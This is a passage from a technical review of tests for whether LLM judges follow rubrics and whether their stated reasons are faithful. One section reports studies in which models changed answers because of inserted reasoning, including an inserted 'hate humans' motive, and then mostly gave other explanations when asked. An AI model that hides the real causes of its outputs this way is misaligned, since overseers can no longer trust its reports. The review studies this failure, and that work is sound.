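| Reversal in the wrong direction | 88 | 17.8% |
| Both responses satisfy the criterion | 107 | 21.7% |
| Both responses violate the criterion | 112 | 22.7% |

Tossing a coin for each response would produce the expected reversal in 25% of pairs, so Qwen did only somewhat better than chance. Qwen accepted 59% of the responses Mistral wrote to satisfy the criterion and 40% of those Mistral wrote to violate it.

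In the other experiment, the researchers used 1,000 conversations with answers from Gemma and Llama. They kept each answer fixed and had Mistral reverse the criterion. Qwen's verdict reversed for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. Qwen marked another 82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's as violating both the original criterion and its reverse.

Those verdicts may be right. If the original criterion is "recommends the correct dose" and the reversed one is "recommends an incorrect dose", an answer that gives no dose fails both. Only an exact negation, such as "does not recommend the correct dose", would require the verdict to change. The researchers checked by hand that each new criterion reversed the intended meaning, but this doesn't guarantee an exact negation, so the low reversal rates can't be treated as error rates.

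The response experiment is more informative, but it also has weaknesses. Mistral-7B is a small model and may have failed to satisfy some of the physician-written criteria when it tried, in which case Qwen was right to reject both responses. A manual check reduces this risk, but the researchers don't report how many pairs it removed or corrected. They also used random sampling for all model queries and did not measure how often Qwen changed its verdict when it judged the same response again, so some of the 88 reversals in the wrong direction may be noise.

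Qwen2.5-7B is also far weaker than current judges. In Sharma, Kenstler and Liu's *RubricRobustness*, scores on HealthBench and another rubric-based benchmark fell sharply when the researchers negated sentences in the responses. This doesn't contradict the 37.7% figure, because an average score can fall even if many individual verdicts stay the same. But it does show that rubric-based scoring can be sensitive to what a response says.

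Newer judges also rely more on the rubric. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested three LLM judges on essays from the Thai bar exam. Withholding the official grading regulation raised GPT-5.4 Pro's average score by 0.87 points and lowered agreement among the three judges from 0.77 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Automated judges may apply a rubric more literally than people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes two ChatGPT answers that each contained a false claim, one of them that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of the three human raters gave each answer the top level for accuracy. All five automated judges chose "Partially accurate", and the three LLMs among them named the false claim. These are only two examples, but the judges rejected the top level for the reason stated in the rubric.

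### Testing reversals and rewordings together

Uyar's *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* combines the two checks to test what Uyar calls criterion fidelity, meaning that a judge's verdict changes when the criterion's meaning changes but not when only its wording does. The paper is by an independent researcher and appears not to have been formally published, so its results need replication.

Each test uses a family of four criteria for the same pair of candidate texts: a base criterion, two paraphrases of it, and a counterfactual criterion that should make the other candidate win. Uyar presents the candidates to the judge in both orders and averages the log-probabilities it assigns to each candidate.

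In the QA-Key families, the criterion is an answer key. For a question about the currency of São Tomé and Príncipe, the base key gives the dobra and the counterfactual key gives the Eastern Caribbean dollar. Qwen2.5-14B chose the dobra under all four criteria, so its choice reflected prior knowledge rather than the counterfactual key.

The other set, BioRubric, removes this conflict. Both candidates are true two-sentence biographies of the same person, and they differ in one fact. In one family, the person worked in happiness according to one biography and in management according to the other. The base rubric gives more weight to happiness, and the counterfactual rubric to management.

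The table shows the results for 600 families of each kind. The last two columns include only families in which the judge got the base criterion right.

| Test and judge | Base correct | All four correct | Counterfactual correct | Both paraphrases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-Key, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| QA-Key, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 100% |
| BioRubric, Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3% | 49.8% | 74.0% | 89.6% |
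| BioRubric, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% |

Part of the gap that Uyar emphasises between the first two columns of results follows from arithmetic. A judge that got each criterion right 78.3% of the time, independently, would get all four right only 38% of the time. The last two columns are better evidence, because both judges did worse on one counterfactual than on two paraphrases together, although two chances to fail should make the paraphrases harder. The judges were therefore more likely to fail when the meaning changed than when only the wording did.

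The BioRubric result is directly relevant to stated weights because the counterfactual changes only those weights. It is consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that naming criteria in a rubric doesn't set their weights.

Much of the failure came from the order of the candidates. On BioRubric, Llama chose a different biography in 94.4% of cases when the order was reversed. If the explanation for such a choice is that the rubric rewards work in management, it leaves out the main cause. Order was not the only problem. Among the 184 families in which Qwen's choices did not depend on order, the gap between base accuracy and getting all four right was still 21.7 percentage points.

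Uyar also tried a stricter prompt, telling the judges to follow the criterion exactly. On BioRubric, this raised the share of families that Qwen got entirely right from 49.8% to 67.0%, but lowered Llama's from 21.7% to 13.2%. Under this prompt, Llama chose the first biography 99.4% of the time. Both judges are small and several generations old, so these rates may not hold for current models.

### Reversing the scale

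The numbers in a rubric are only labels for its descriptions. If 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor, a judge should give a good answer a low number. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, used this to test seven judges on five benchmarks. They reversed the scale, kept the criteria the same, and converted each reversed score $s$ back to the normal scale:

$$\tilde{s} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s$$

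When a 1-to-5 scale is reversed, a score of *s* converts back to 6 − *s* on the normal scale. A judge that gives an answer 4 on the normal scale should give it 2 on the reversed scale, which converts back to 4. A judge biased toward the number 4 will give 4 again, which converts to 2.

To allow for the noise floor, Kim and colleagues scored every text twice on the normal scale and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

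Here $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the share of identical scores in the two normal runs, and $A_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of identical scores between a normal run and the converted reversed run. The difference, called the deficit, is the extra disagreement that comes with reversing the scale. The table gives results for five of the judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries.

| Judge | Agreement, normal scale repeated | Agreement, scale reversed | Deficit |
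|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 |

Reversing the scale accounts for much more of Gemma's disagreement than of GPT-5.4's, because Gemma almost always repeats its scores on the normal scale. Without correcting for this consistency, Gemma and GPT-5.4 look about equally robust, at 0.808 and 0.819.

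The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above the researchers' threshold of 0.02 in 30. In 25 of those 30, the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero. Even recent judges therefore commonly rely on the usual direction of the scale, though often only slightly. GPT-5.4, for instance, had a deficit of 0.017 on one benchmark and zero on another.

The deficit can understate this reliance, because the midpoint of a five-point scale, 3, converts to 3. A judge that gave every text a 3 would have a deficit of zero. A ten-point scale has no such midpoint, which may partly explain why the largest deficit in the study (0.333, for Gemma) was on the only benchmark with a ten-point scale. Exact matches are also harder on a longer scale.

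For six of the seven judges on SummEval, the effect was smallest for consistency, which a judge can check against the source document, and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges follow a rubric more closely when they can compare the text with something outside it. On another benchmark, safety was among the most affected qualities even though its criteria were fairly explicit. If the pattern holds, a coherence score is less likely than a consistency score to reflect the rubric's descriptions alone.

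As a remedy, Kim and colleagues averaged the normal score with the converted reversed score. Compared with a single normal run, this improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 settings and accuracy on pairs of responses in 17 of 21. However, averaging any two runs can reduce noise. When they compared this mixed average with the average of two normal runs and the average of two reversed runs, none of 20 settings showed a clear advantage over both, so most of the benefit may come from scoring twice.

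Averaging the scores also doesn't reconcile the written explanations. If a judge gives a response 4 on the normal scale and the equivalent of 2 on the reversed one, the average is 3, but one explanation supports a 4 and the other supports a 2.

### Rewording that shifts a judge's preferences

Rewording a rubric can cause problems that ordinary validation misses. *When Rubrics Backfire*, a conference paper on the ICLR site, describes edits that kept the criteria and preserved a judge's benchmark performance, but lowered its accuracy in its intended domain by 27.9% in the worst case. The paper calls this effect rubric-induced preference drift. Models trained on the judge's preferences picked up the same bias.

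Shortening a rubric has had mixed effects on accuracy. Yoshida (2025), in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, found that three of four LLMs scored English learners' essays about as accurately with a simplified rubric as with the full one. But in *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), replacing a detailed essay rubric with a generic one lowered Llama 4's agreement with human graders on one set of essays from 0.638 to 0.561. Neither result shows how closely the models followed the rubric's text, because a model can keep the same average accuracy while changing its scores for many individual essays.

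### Deleting one criterion

The most direct test of a dimension's role is to delete it from the prompt and score the same texts again. Few studies do this. Most rubric ablations remove the whole rubric or its detailed descriptions, and others drop a dimension from a formula without running the judge again.

One exception is *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026), which used Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether AI agents had completed customer-service tasks. The researchers deleted each of the rubric's five criteria in turn and had the model judge the same 62 test cases, of which 52 were failures.

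| Criterion deleted | Accuracy | Failures judged as successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 11.5% |
| Request fulfilment | 75.8% | 13.5% |
| Tool usage | 79.0% | 9.6% |
| Authentication | 77.4% | 11.5% |
| Order verification | 77.4% | 11.5% |
| User communication | 77.4% | 11.5% |

Quinn and colleagues conclude that request fulfilment does the most to prevent the judge from passing failed tasks. But each change in the table is a net difference of one case. With so few cases, the results can't establish which criterion matters most.

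In one case, a booking failed because the payment amount was wrong, but the agent told the customer that it had succeeded. The judge correctly failed the agent but cited "Successful Authentication" as the main criterion violated, although a wrong payment amount is not an authentication problem. Deleting that criterion left all the totals unchanged, so the judge still failed the agent without it, unless a change in another case offset a different verdict in this one. The judge's breakdown also mentioned order verification and request fulfilment, either of which could have been enough for the same verdict.

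Deleting a criterion can also change the verdicts on the others when a judge rates them all in one response. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this effect by comparing verdicts on criteria judged together with verdicts on the same criteria judged alone. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7% of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of answers. Noise explains little of this, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated a judgment.

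In one example from the study, a smaller model gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it rated them separately. When it rated them together with readability, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. So if deleting grammar from a rubric changes the overall score, the cause could be the loss of the grammar rating or a shift in the remaining ratings. To tell which, the tester needs to record the remaining ratings and also delete an irrelevant criterion for comparison.

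### How a judge can pass and still give a false reason

A judge that passed every test in this section would be using the rubric's wording. Its explanation of a particular score could still be false, because the tests compare scores under different rubrics and don't examine the explanations.

Suppose that a judge gives evidence a weight of 0.5 and grammar and organisation 0.25 each, as its rubric requires. It rates an essay 2 for grammar, 4 for organisation and 2 for evidence:

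$$y = 0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.5$$

The judge then generates a comment that attributes the low score mainly to grammar, perhaps because spelling mistakes are easy to point to. But raising grammar to 4 would lift the overall score only to 3, while raising evidence to 4 would lift it to 3.5. The comment can name the wrong dimension even if the judge's scores change correctly whenever a criterion is reversed and stay the same whenever one is reworded.

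To test the comment, the tester has to delete the dimension that the judge named from the rubric for this essay, do the same for each of the others, and compare the scores. With the remaining weights rescaled to add to 1, deleting grammar raises the score from 2.5 to 2.67, and deleting evidence raises it to 3. Evidence therefore lowered this essay's score more than grammar did. An average over many essays could not have shown this, because the same comment would be true of an essay with strong evidence and poor grammar.

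## Removing cited evidence and altering stated reasons

Besides editing single qualities or the rubric, a tester can check the explanation directly by deleting the passages a scorer cites or altering the scorer's written reasons.

### Deleting sentences from classroom transcripts

Bueno and colleagues used 6,005 transcript segments, each covering 15 minutes, from more than 1,600 elementary mathematics lessons. Each segment has one expert's rating of the teacher's feedback. The researchers fine-tuned eight small language models on 4,775 segments and tested these models and nine prompted LLMs on the other 1,230. The study has no overall score, so it can show which sentences drove a dimension score but not whether dimension scores drive an overall one.

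For the fine-tuned models, SHAP chose the sentences to delete. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the team is the set $N$ of all $n$ sentences in a segment. The share of sentence $i$ is its average effect on the predicted score $f$ when it joins each possible selection $S$ of the other sentences:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

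Shapley values can credit redundant sentences that single deletions miss. Suppose a segment would score 3 without two particular sentences and 4 with either or both. Deleting either one alone leaves the score at 4, so each seems irrelevant. But each raises the score by 1 point when added before the other and by 0 when added after it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. A long segment has too many combinations of sentences to try them all, so SHAP uses a sample.

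The LLMs chose their ten sentences themselves, in order of importance, from a prompt that included a score for the segment.

The researchers deleted each set of ten one sentence at a time. The steps add up, so the average change per deletion depends only on the first and last scores:

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{f(x) - f(x \setminus \{r_1, \ldots, r_{10}\})}{10}$$

For six of the models, they also deleted random sentences of matched length.

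| Scorer | Who or what chose the sentences | Fall per deletion, chosen sentences | Fall per deletion, random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
| DeBERTaV3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The LLM | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | The LLM | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |
| Qwen3 235B | The LLM | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |

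All six scores fell further when the chosen sentences were removed. For Mistral Small, however, the difference after all ten deletions was only 0.017 points on a seven-point scale. The study doesn't give confidence intervals, and without them a difference this small doesn't show that Mistral depended on the sentences it chose.

These are also signed averages, so deletions of good and bad feedback can cancel out and hide larger effects.

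### Shapley values compared with LLM-chosen sentences

The sizes of the shifts don't support Bueno and colleagues' conclusion that SHAP gives more faithful explanations than LLMs do. Qwen3 235B, an LLM, had the largest shift, and the average shifts for the two groups were nearly equal, at 0.0180 for the eight fine-tuned models and 0.0168 for the nine LLMs.

The conclusion looks stronger when shifts are measured relative to the spread of each model's ratings. BERT large gave most segments similar ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.41, while Qwen's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.13, so a shift of 0.3 points is a much bigger change for BERT. After subtracting the effect of random deletion, deleting the ten chosen sentences moved BERT's ratings by 0.60 standard deviations and Qwen's by 0.38. The shifts ranged from 0.51 to 0.71 for the three fine-tuned models in the table and from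 0.02 to 0.38 for the three LLMs. DeBERTa, whose ratings hardly seemed to change before this adjustment, has the largest shift on this measure.

Qwen's result is also less reliable because it depends heavily on the tenth deletion. Its score had fallen by 0.247 points after nine deletions and by 0.388 after ten, so more than a third of the drop came from removing the sentence it ranked as least important of the ten. After nine deletions, BERT large's score had fallen further, by 0.315. The study doesn't explain Qwen's jump, but Qwen often returned fewer than ten sentences, so the last step may not cover the same transcripts as the earlier ones.

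A more basic problem is that SHAP explained the fine-tuned models while the LLMs' lists explained the LLMs, so a difference in results could come from the method or from the models. SHAP also has an advantage in the deletion test because it works by scoring many versions of a segment with sentences missing, which is close to what the test measures. An LLM that lists ten sentences in a single reply does not have those scores.

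The prompt also described the score as "annotated by an expert" and asked for sentences relevant to feedback quality, such as questions that prompt students to think. It did not ask the LLMs to explain their own ratings. An LLM following this prompt would look for sentences that justify an expert's rating. These may differ from the sentences that influenced its own rating, even if the model could identify those.

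The fairest comparison applies both methods to one scorer. When the researchers deleted the LLMs' sentences from the input to the fine-tuned models, scores changed much less than when they deleted SHAP's, as expected, because SHAP had analysed those very models. More surprisingly, deleting the top SHAP sentence often changed an LLM's rating sharply, although SHAP had analysed a different model. Later deletions added little. Random deletions barely changed the LLMs' ratings, so editing the transcript probably wasn't the cause. This is the study's best evidence for SHAP, but it still compares SHAP with sentences that an LLM picked to justify a rating it had not produced.

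The two methods rarely chose the same sentences. Their average Jaccard similarity (shared sentences divided by distinct sentences across both lists) was 0.085. Two lists of ten sentences score 0.053 if they share one sentence and 0.111 if they share two. Two random lists of ten from a 100-sentence segment would share one on average, so the agreement may be little better than chance. The low overlap does not prove either method wrong, since two scorers can give similar ratings for different reasons.

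The fine-tuned models had learned very little about feedback quality. Only four of the eight had a lower mean squared error than a constant guess, and the best improved on it by 3% (1.31 against 1.35). SHAP may therefore describe these models accurately even though its selections included "635." and a speaker label with no words after it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that deletion tests are unreliable for LLMs in general, because an LLM may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or react to something odd in the edited text. The first possibility is not really a fault in the test. If a judge's rating stays the same after a sentence it cited is deleted, the citation is suspect whatever the judge relied on instead, and the paper allows for this reading. The second is more serious for transcripts, where deleting a question can make the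 student's reply look like nonsense. Deleting random sentences for comparison controls for this only partly, because important sentences may leave bigger gaps in a conversation than random ones.

The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its authors make. SHAP found sentences that influenced the fine-tuned scorers, and some of these also influenced LLMs. The study leaves open whether an LLM can identify the sentences that influenced its own rating.

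### Editing the list of errors

Some LLM evaluators mark specific errors in a text, such as a mistranslated phrase, and then give a final score. In *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek (2025) tested such evaluators for natural language generation (NLG), which includes summarisation and translation. They changed the evaluator's explanation in controlled ways and recorded the effect on the final score. Several popular LLM evaluators did not consistently produce faithful explanations.

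Altering an evaluator's stated reasons is more like forcing a dimension score than deleting sentences from a transcript. Suppose an evaluator lists two errors in a translation and gives it 70 out of 100. If the tester edits the list and the evaluator continues from there, removing an error should raise the score and adding one should lower it. The translation stays the same, so any change in the score must come from the list.

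If deleting an error from the list doesn't change the score, the list may have no effect on the score, or the evaluator may have detected the error again when it reread the translation. To find out which, the tester can correct the error in the translation itself. The score should then rise only if the error had affected it.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes three ways to alter reasons written in ordinary sentences: cutting off a third of the explanation, adding mistakes to it, and paraphrasing it. In the first two cases, a larger change in the model's prediction counts as more faithful. For paraphrases the scoring is reversed:

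$$\text{faithfulness}_{\text{mistakes}} = |\hat{z} - \hat{z}'| \qquad \text{faithfulness}_{\text{paraphrase}} = 1 - |\hat{z} - \hat{z}'|$$

$\hat{z}$ and $\hat{z}'$ are the predictions before and after the change. If adding mistakes lowers a prediction from 0.9 to 0.4, the first measure is 0.5. If paraphrasing lowers it from 0.9 to 0.85, the second is 0.95. As with reworded rubrics, the paraphrase test is useful only alongside one of the others, because a judge whose predictions didn't depend on its comments would score a perfect 1.

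### Evidence cited by human tutors

In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined how much the evidence cited by human graders matters. Ten tutors produced 400 gradings of 100 narrative essays by secondary school students. They scored ten dimensions, such as plot and accuracy, worth 40 marks in total, and linked passages in the essays to the dimensions they illustrated. The researchers report that removing a dimension from these records greatly changed the score they could rebuild, but removing cited passages barely changed it. They suggest that tutors may have chosen the passages afterwards to justify their scores.

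The researchers reconstructed a score from the records while keeping the tutors' original marks fixed. The tutors never graded an essay with a passage removed, so the researchers acknowledge that the results don't show what caused the marks.

The formula also makes the result on cited passages nearly automatic. For tutor $t$, essay $e$ and dimension $r$, with $S$ the set of cited passages, the support for the dimension is

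$$p(t,e,r) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{\text{marks}(r)}{\text{max marks}(r)}$$

Every cited passage contributes the same number, the share of the marks that the tutor gave on that dimension. Deleting a passage therefore doesn't change the average unless it is the only one, in which case the support falls to zero. For example, one tutor gave an essay a third of the marks for characters and cited four passages. If one passage is deleted, the average of the remaining three is still a third.

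The reconstructed score is a weighted sum of these values, so removing a dimension can change it a great deal. Removing description lowered the score by 33.7% on average across the tutors, theme depth by 23.2% and characters by 19.5%. Removing opening, ending or plot typically changed it by less than 1%. The weights depend largely on how much each dimension's support varied between a tutor's essays, so a dimension on which every essay did equally well would get little or no weight, even if it counted for many marks.

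The researchers then compared dimensions that had large effects with those that had small effects and found a highly significant difference. But they had grouped the dimensions by the results of the same kind of removal, so the difference was almost certain to appear.

The dimension scores do determine these tutors' totals, because each total is the sum of those scores, but it is unclear how the tutors arrived at the dimension scores. Talsania and colleagues believe that tutors usually form an overall judgment first and justify it later, which would make them impression-driven scorers. Testing this would require tutors to grade matched essays with and without the cited passages. Their results are not direct evidence about automated scorers, although models trained on such gradings could learn to cite passages in the same way.

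### Misleading labels and locked notes

The tests above check the reasons that a scorer gives. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether LLM judges were influenced by something that shouldn't matter, a label saying where a summary came from. Five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, the same LLM had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was clearly better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

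The judges saw the pairs without labels, with the first summary labelled as an LLM's work and the second as that of a traditional program, and with these labels swapped. They used three protocols:

- a direct verdict with a brief explanation;
- a dimension-guided verdict, with instructions to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency;
- locked notes, in which the judge scores each dimension from 0 to 5 using only its finished notes and their supporting quotations, then adds up the scores.

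The table shows the range across the five judges.

| Protocol | Outcome | No labels | First labelled as LLM | Labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Prefers first | 46–55% | 75–100% | 75–100% |
| | Tie | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dimension-guided | Prefers first | 10–21% | 66–92% | 65–90% |
| | Tie | 71–84% | 8–22% | 7–21% |
| Locked notes | Prefers first | 3–9% | 4–9% | 4–9% |
| | Tie | 82–94% | 83–93% | 82–92% |

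Showing labels had a large effect under the first two protocols, but the judges kept preferring the first summary after the labels were swapped. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the effect as anchoring on the labels, yet a judge that trusted them should have switched to the second summary. Under the direct protocol, the study's measure of label-following was at its maximum with the original labels and about zero with the swapped ones, as a fixed preference for the first summary would produce. Something about the labelled prompt changed the verdicts, but apparently not the content of the labels. The researchers randomised the order of presentation, so it isn't clear what caused the preference.

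The evidence that explanations adopted the labels is even weaker. When the verdict stayed the same after the labels appeared, the researchers scored an explanation 1 if its wording was closer to the favoured label and 0 if it was closer to the other. Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43, so even its explanations were closer to the favoured label less than half the time.

The results for the dimension-guided protocol still suggest that naming dimensions is not enough to make a judge reliable. Without labels, these judges recognised most pairs as ties, but with labels they usually declared a winner. They were also the most affected by padding. Adding redundant text to one summary moved verdicts towards it by 9 to 14 percentage points under this protocol, compared with 4 to 11 for direct verdicts and at most 2 for locked notes. However, the printed dimension-guided prompt requests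 only a verdict and a short explanation, so the judges may not have assessed the dimensions separately.

Locked notes nearly removed the effect of the labels, even though the labels remained visible in the prompt. But most of the verdicts were ties, and a judge that called every pair a tie would be unaffected by labels but useless. Adding up whole-number scores also produces ties easily, since two similar summaries may well get the same four scores. Ties were the right answer for most of these pairs, so the protocol still needs to be tested on pairs that clearly differ in quality. The study does compare LLM summaries with much weaker ones from traditional programs, and the judges nearly always preferred the LLM summaries, but it doesn't report these results separately for each protocol.

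### Reasoning that changes the answer but goes unreported

Locked notes are meant to make the written reasons determine the score. Research outside rubric scoring shows that written reasoning can influence a model's output in this way, and that the model may not report the influence later. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) traces the study of unfaithful LLM explanations to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 were among the first to document the problem.

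Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a thought into the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and for each chose an item that the models nearly always included. The inserted thought was an instruction to leave this item out. In one version the reason was plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. In the extreme version, the reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item.

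| Model | Kept the item, extreme reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Kept the item, plausible reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted thought, all three models included the item more than 99% of the time, so the inserted thoughts clearly affected their answers. Yet the models usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. Qwen3-235B usually disclosed the plausible reason but rarely the extreme one, which suggests that a reason's content affects whether a model reports it.

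Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. An answer counted as disclosure only if the model restated the inserted reason and presented it as its own. The researchers also say they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, which is the total number of answers with an inserted thought. If the rates include answers that kept the item, DeepSeek-R1 may have disclosed the plausible reason in up to 63% of the cases where it left the item out. The same correction would raise its rate for the extreme reason to only about 7%.

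Han and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning into the outputs of 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems, and judged 49.7% of the results unfaithful. Most often, this was because a model's reasoning supported one position and its answer gave another, with no explanation for the change. Less often, the inserted reasoning had no effect. One of their seven tasks, deciding whether to accept a research paper, is fairly close to rubric scoring, and failures were less common on it than in mathematics and code.

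The same method would work for an LLM judge. A tester could insert "this essay is too short to earn more than a 3" into the judge's reasoning, check that the score falls, and then ask why the essay didn't get a 4. If the judge cited grammar instead of length, its explanation would be false even though its reasoning had determined the score.

### How a real reason can leave out other causes

An explanation can name a real cause of a score and omit another that matters just as much. Suppose a judge averages its dimension scores and takes off a point if the essay is short. A short essay gets 2 for grammar, 4 for organisation and 3 for evidence, so its overall score is 3 − 1 = 2. The judge comments that grammar lowered the score. When a tester changes the grammar score to 5, the average rises to 4 and the overall score to 3, so the comment passes the test. But lengthening the essay would also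 have raised the overall score to 3, and the comment omits length.

If a model gives an essay a low score because it is short but states other reasons, editing those reasons won't reveal the effect of length, because the essay is equally short in every version. The tester has to change something the explanation leaves out, as Atanasova and colleagues did with inserted words and Marioriyad and colleagues did with labels. This method can detect only the causes that the tester thinks to try.

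A hidden cause can also act through the stated reasons. Suppose another judge averages its dimension scores, and an essay carries a label saying that a professor wrote it. Without the label, the judge gives 3 on all three dimensions. With it, the judge gives 3 for grammar, 4 for organisation and 5 for evidence, which raises the overall score from 3 to 4. The judge's explanation cites the strong evidence. Forcing the evidence score back to 3 lowers the overall score to 3.33, so the stated reason does affect the overall score, but the label caused the high evidence score.

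Locking the notes doesn't prevent this if the judge can see the label while writing them. To separate the two routes, a tester can control the label at each stage. Let $c$ be the prompt without the label, $c'$ the prompt with it, $n(c)$ and $n(c')$ the notes that the judge writes in each case, and $y(c, n)$ the overall score it gives when it sees prompt $c$ and notes $n$:

$$\text{direct effect} = y(c', n(c)) - y(c, n(c))$$

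$$\text{effect through the notes} = y(c, n(c')) - y(c, n(c))$$

For the judge that averages its dimension scores, the direct effect is 0 and the effect through the notes is 1 point. Tapwal and colleagues showed the labels at both stages, so their experiment measures only the combined effect. Locking the notes can reduce a direct effect, but an effect through the notes persists unless the developer hides the label before the judge starts writing.

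## Probing and steering the model's internal representations

In Sunkavalli's data, about half of the halo effect remained when judges rated each dimension in a separate call. One possible cause is that several dimension ratings depend on the same signal inside the model. Researchers can look for such a signal in open-weight models, because they can read and change the numbers these models compute while scoring.

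### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. The activations at the last token of a grading prompt are especially useful because the model computes its score from them.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that a researcher fits to predict something already known about the text, such as its human score:

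$$\hat{y} = b + w \cdot a$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of fitted weights and $b$ a constant. If the probe predicts well on held-out essays, the activations contain that information.

A contrastive direction describes how activations differ between two sets of texts. For dimension $j$, the researcher takes the average activations for a set of good essays, subtracts the average for versions with quality $j$ damaged, and scales the result to a length of 1:

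$$v_j = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{original}} - \bar{a}_{\text{damaged } j}}{\lVert \bar{a}_{\text{original}} - \bar{a}_{\text{damaged } j} \rVert}$$

Steering adds this direction to the activations while the model is scoring:

$$a' = a + \alpha\, m\, v_j$$

where $m$ is the typical length of the activations at that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If steering in the grammar direction raises the score, the score depends on something that the direction captures. That something may not be grammar alone, because the direction includes every consistent difference between the two sets of essays.

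### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Amnesic Probing* using BERT, which predicts words from its final activations. They fitted probes for six linguistic properties, removed every direction the probes could use, and had BERT predict the words again. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for two of the properties.

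| | Part of speech (12 classes) | Whether a word starts a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 92.3% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the most common class | 31.8% | 59.3% |
| Word prediction, nothing removed | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Word prediction, property removed | 61.9% | 94.2% |
| Word prediction, random directions removed | 89.7% | 93.8% |

The probes easily found both part-of-speech and phrase-boundary information, but only removing the part-of-speech information hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result doesn't show that they are useless throughout the model.

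Probes can also predict essay dimension scores. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to human dimension scores for essays on seven writing tasks and tested them on an eighth. With activations from Qwen3-8B, agreement with human raters (quadratic weighted kappa) was 0.649 for content, 0.590 for organisation and 0.542 for conventions. These figures are too high because the researchers fitted a probe to each part of the model and used the test essays to pick the best one.

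Chi and colleagues also found different directions for different dimensions and concluded that the model adapts its perspective to each one. But they did not change the activations, so the model might not use any of these directions when it scores an essay.

### What 25 base models represent

Huang and colleagues used both probing and steering. They tested 25 models with 0.13 to 10.31 billion parameters. All were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They used 75 responses from BESTEP, a test of academic English for college students in Taiwan. Human raters had given each response an overall score.

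For every model, task and layer, they predicted each response's human score using a probe fitted to all the other responses. The table shows $R^2$ at each model's best layer, averaged over the 25 models. Choosing the best layer inflates $R^2$, so the last column counts only models whose $R^2$ was higher than with randomly shuffled scores, after a correction for the number of layers.

| Task | Responses | Average length | Mean peak $R^2$ | Models above chance |
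|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 21 | 47 words | 0.432 | 9 of 25 |
| Opinion email | 24 | 117 words | 0.633 | 22 of 25 |
| Essay | 30 | 214 words | 0.773 | 25 of 25 |

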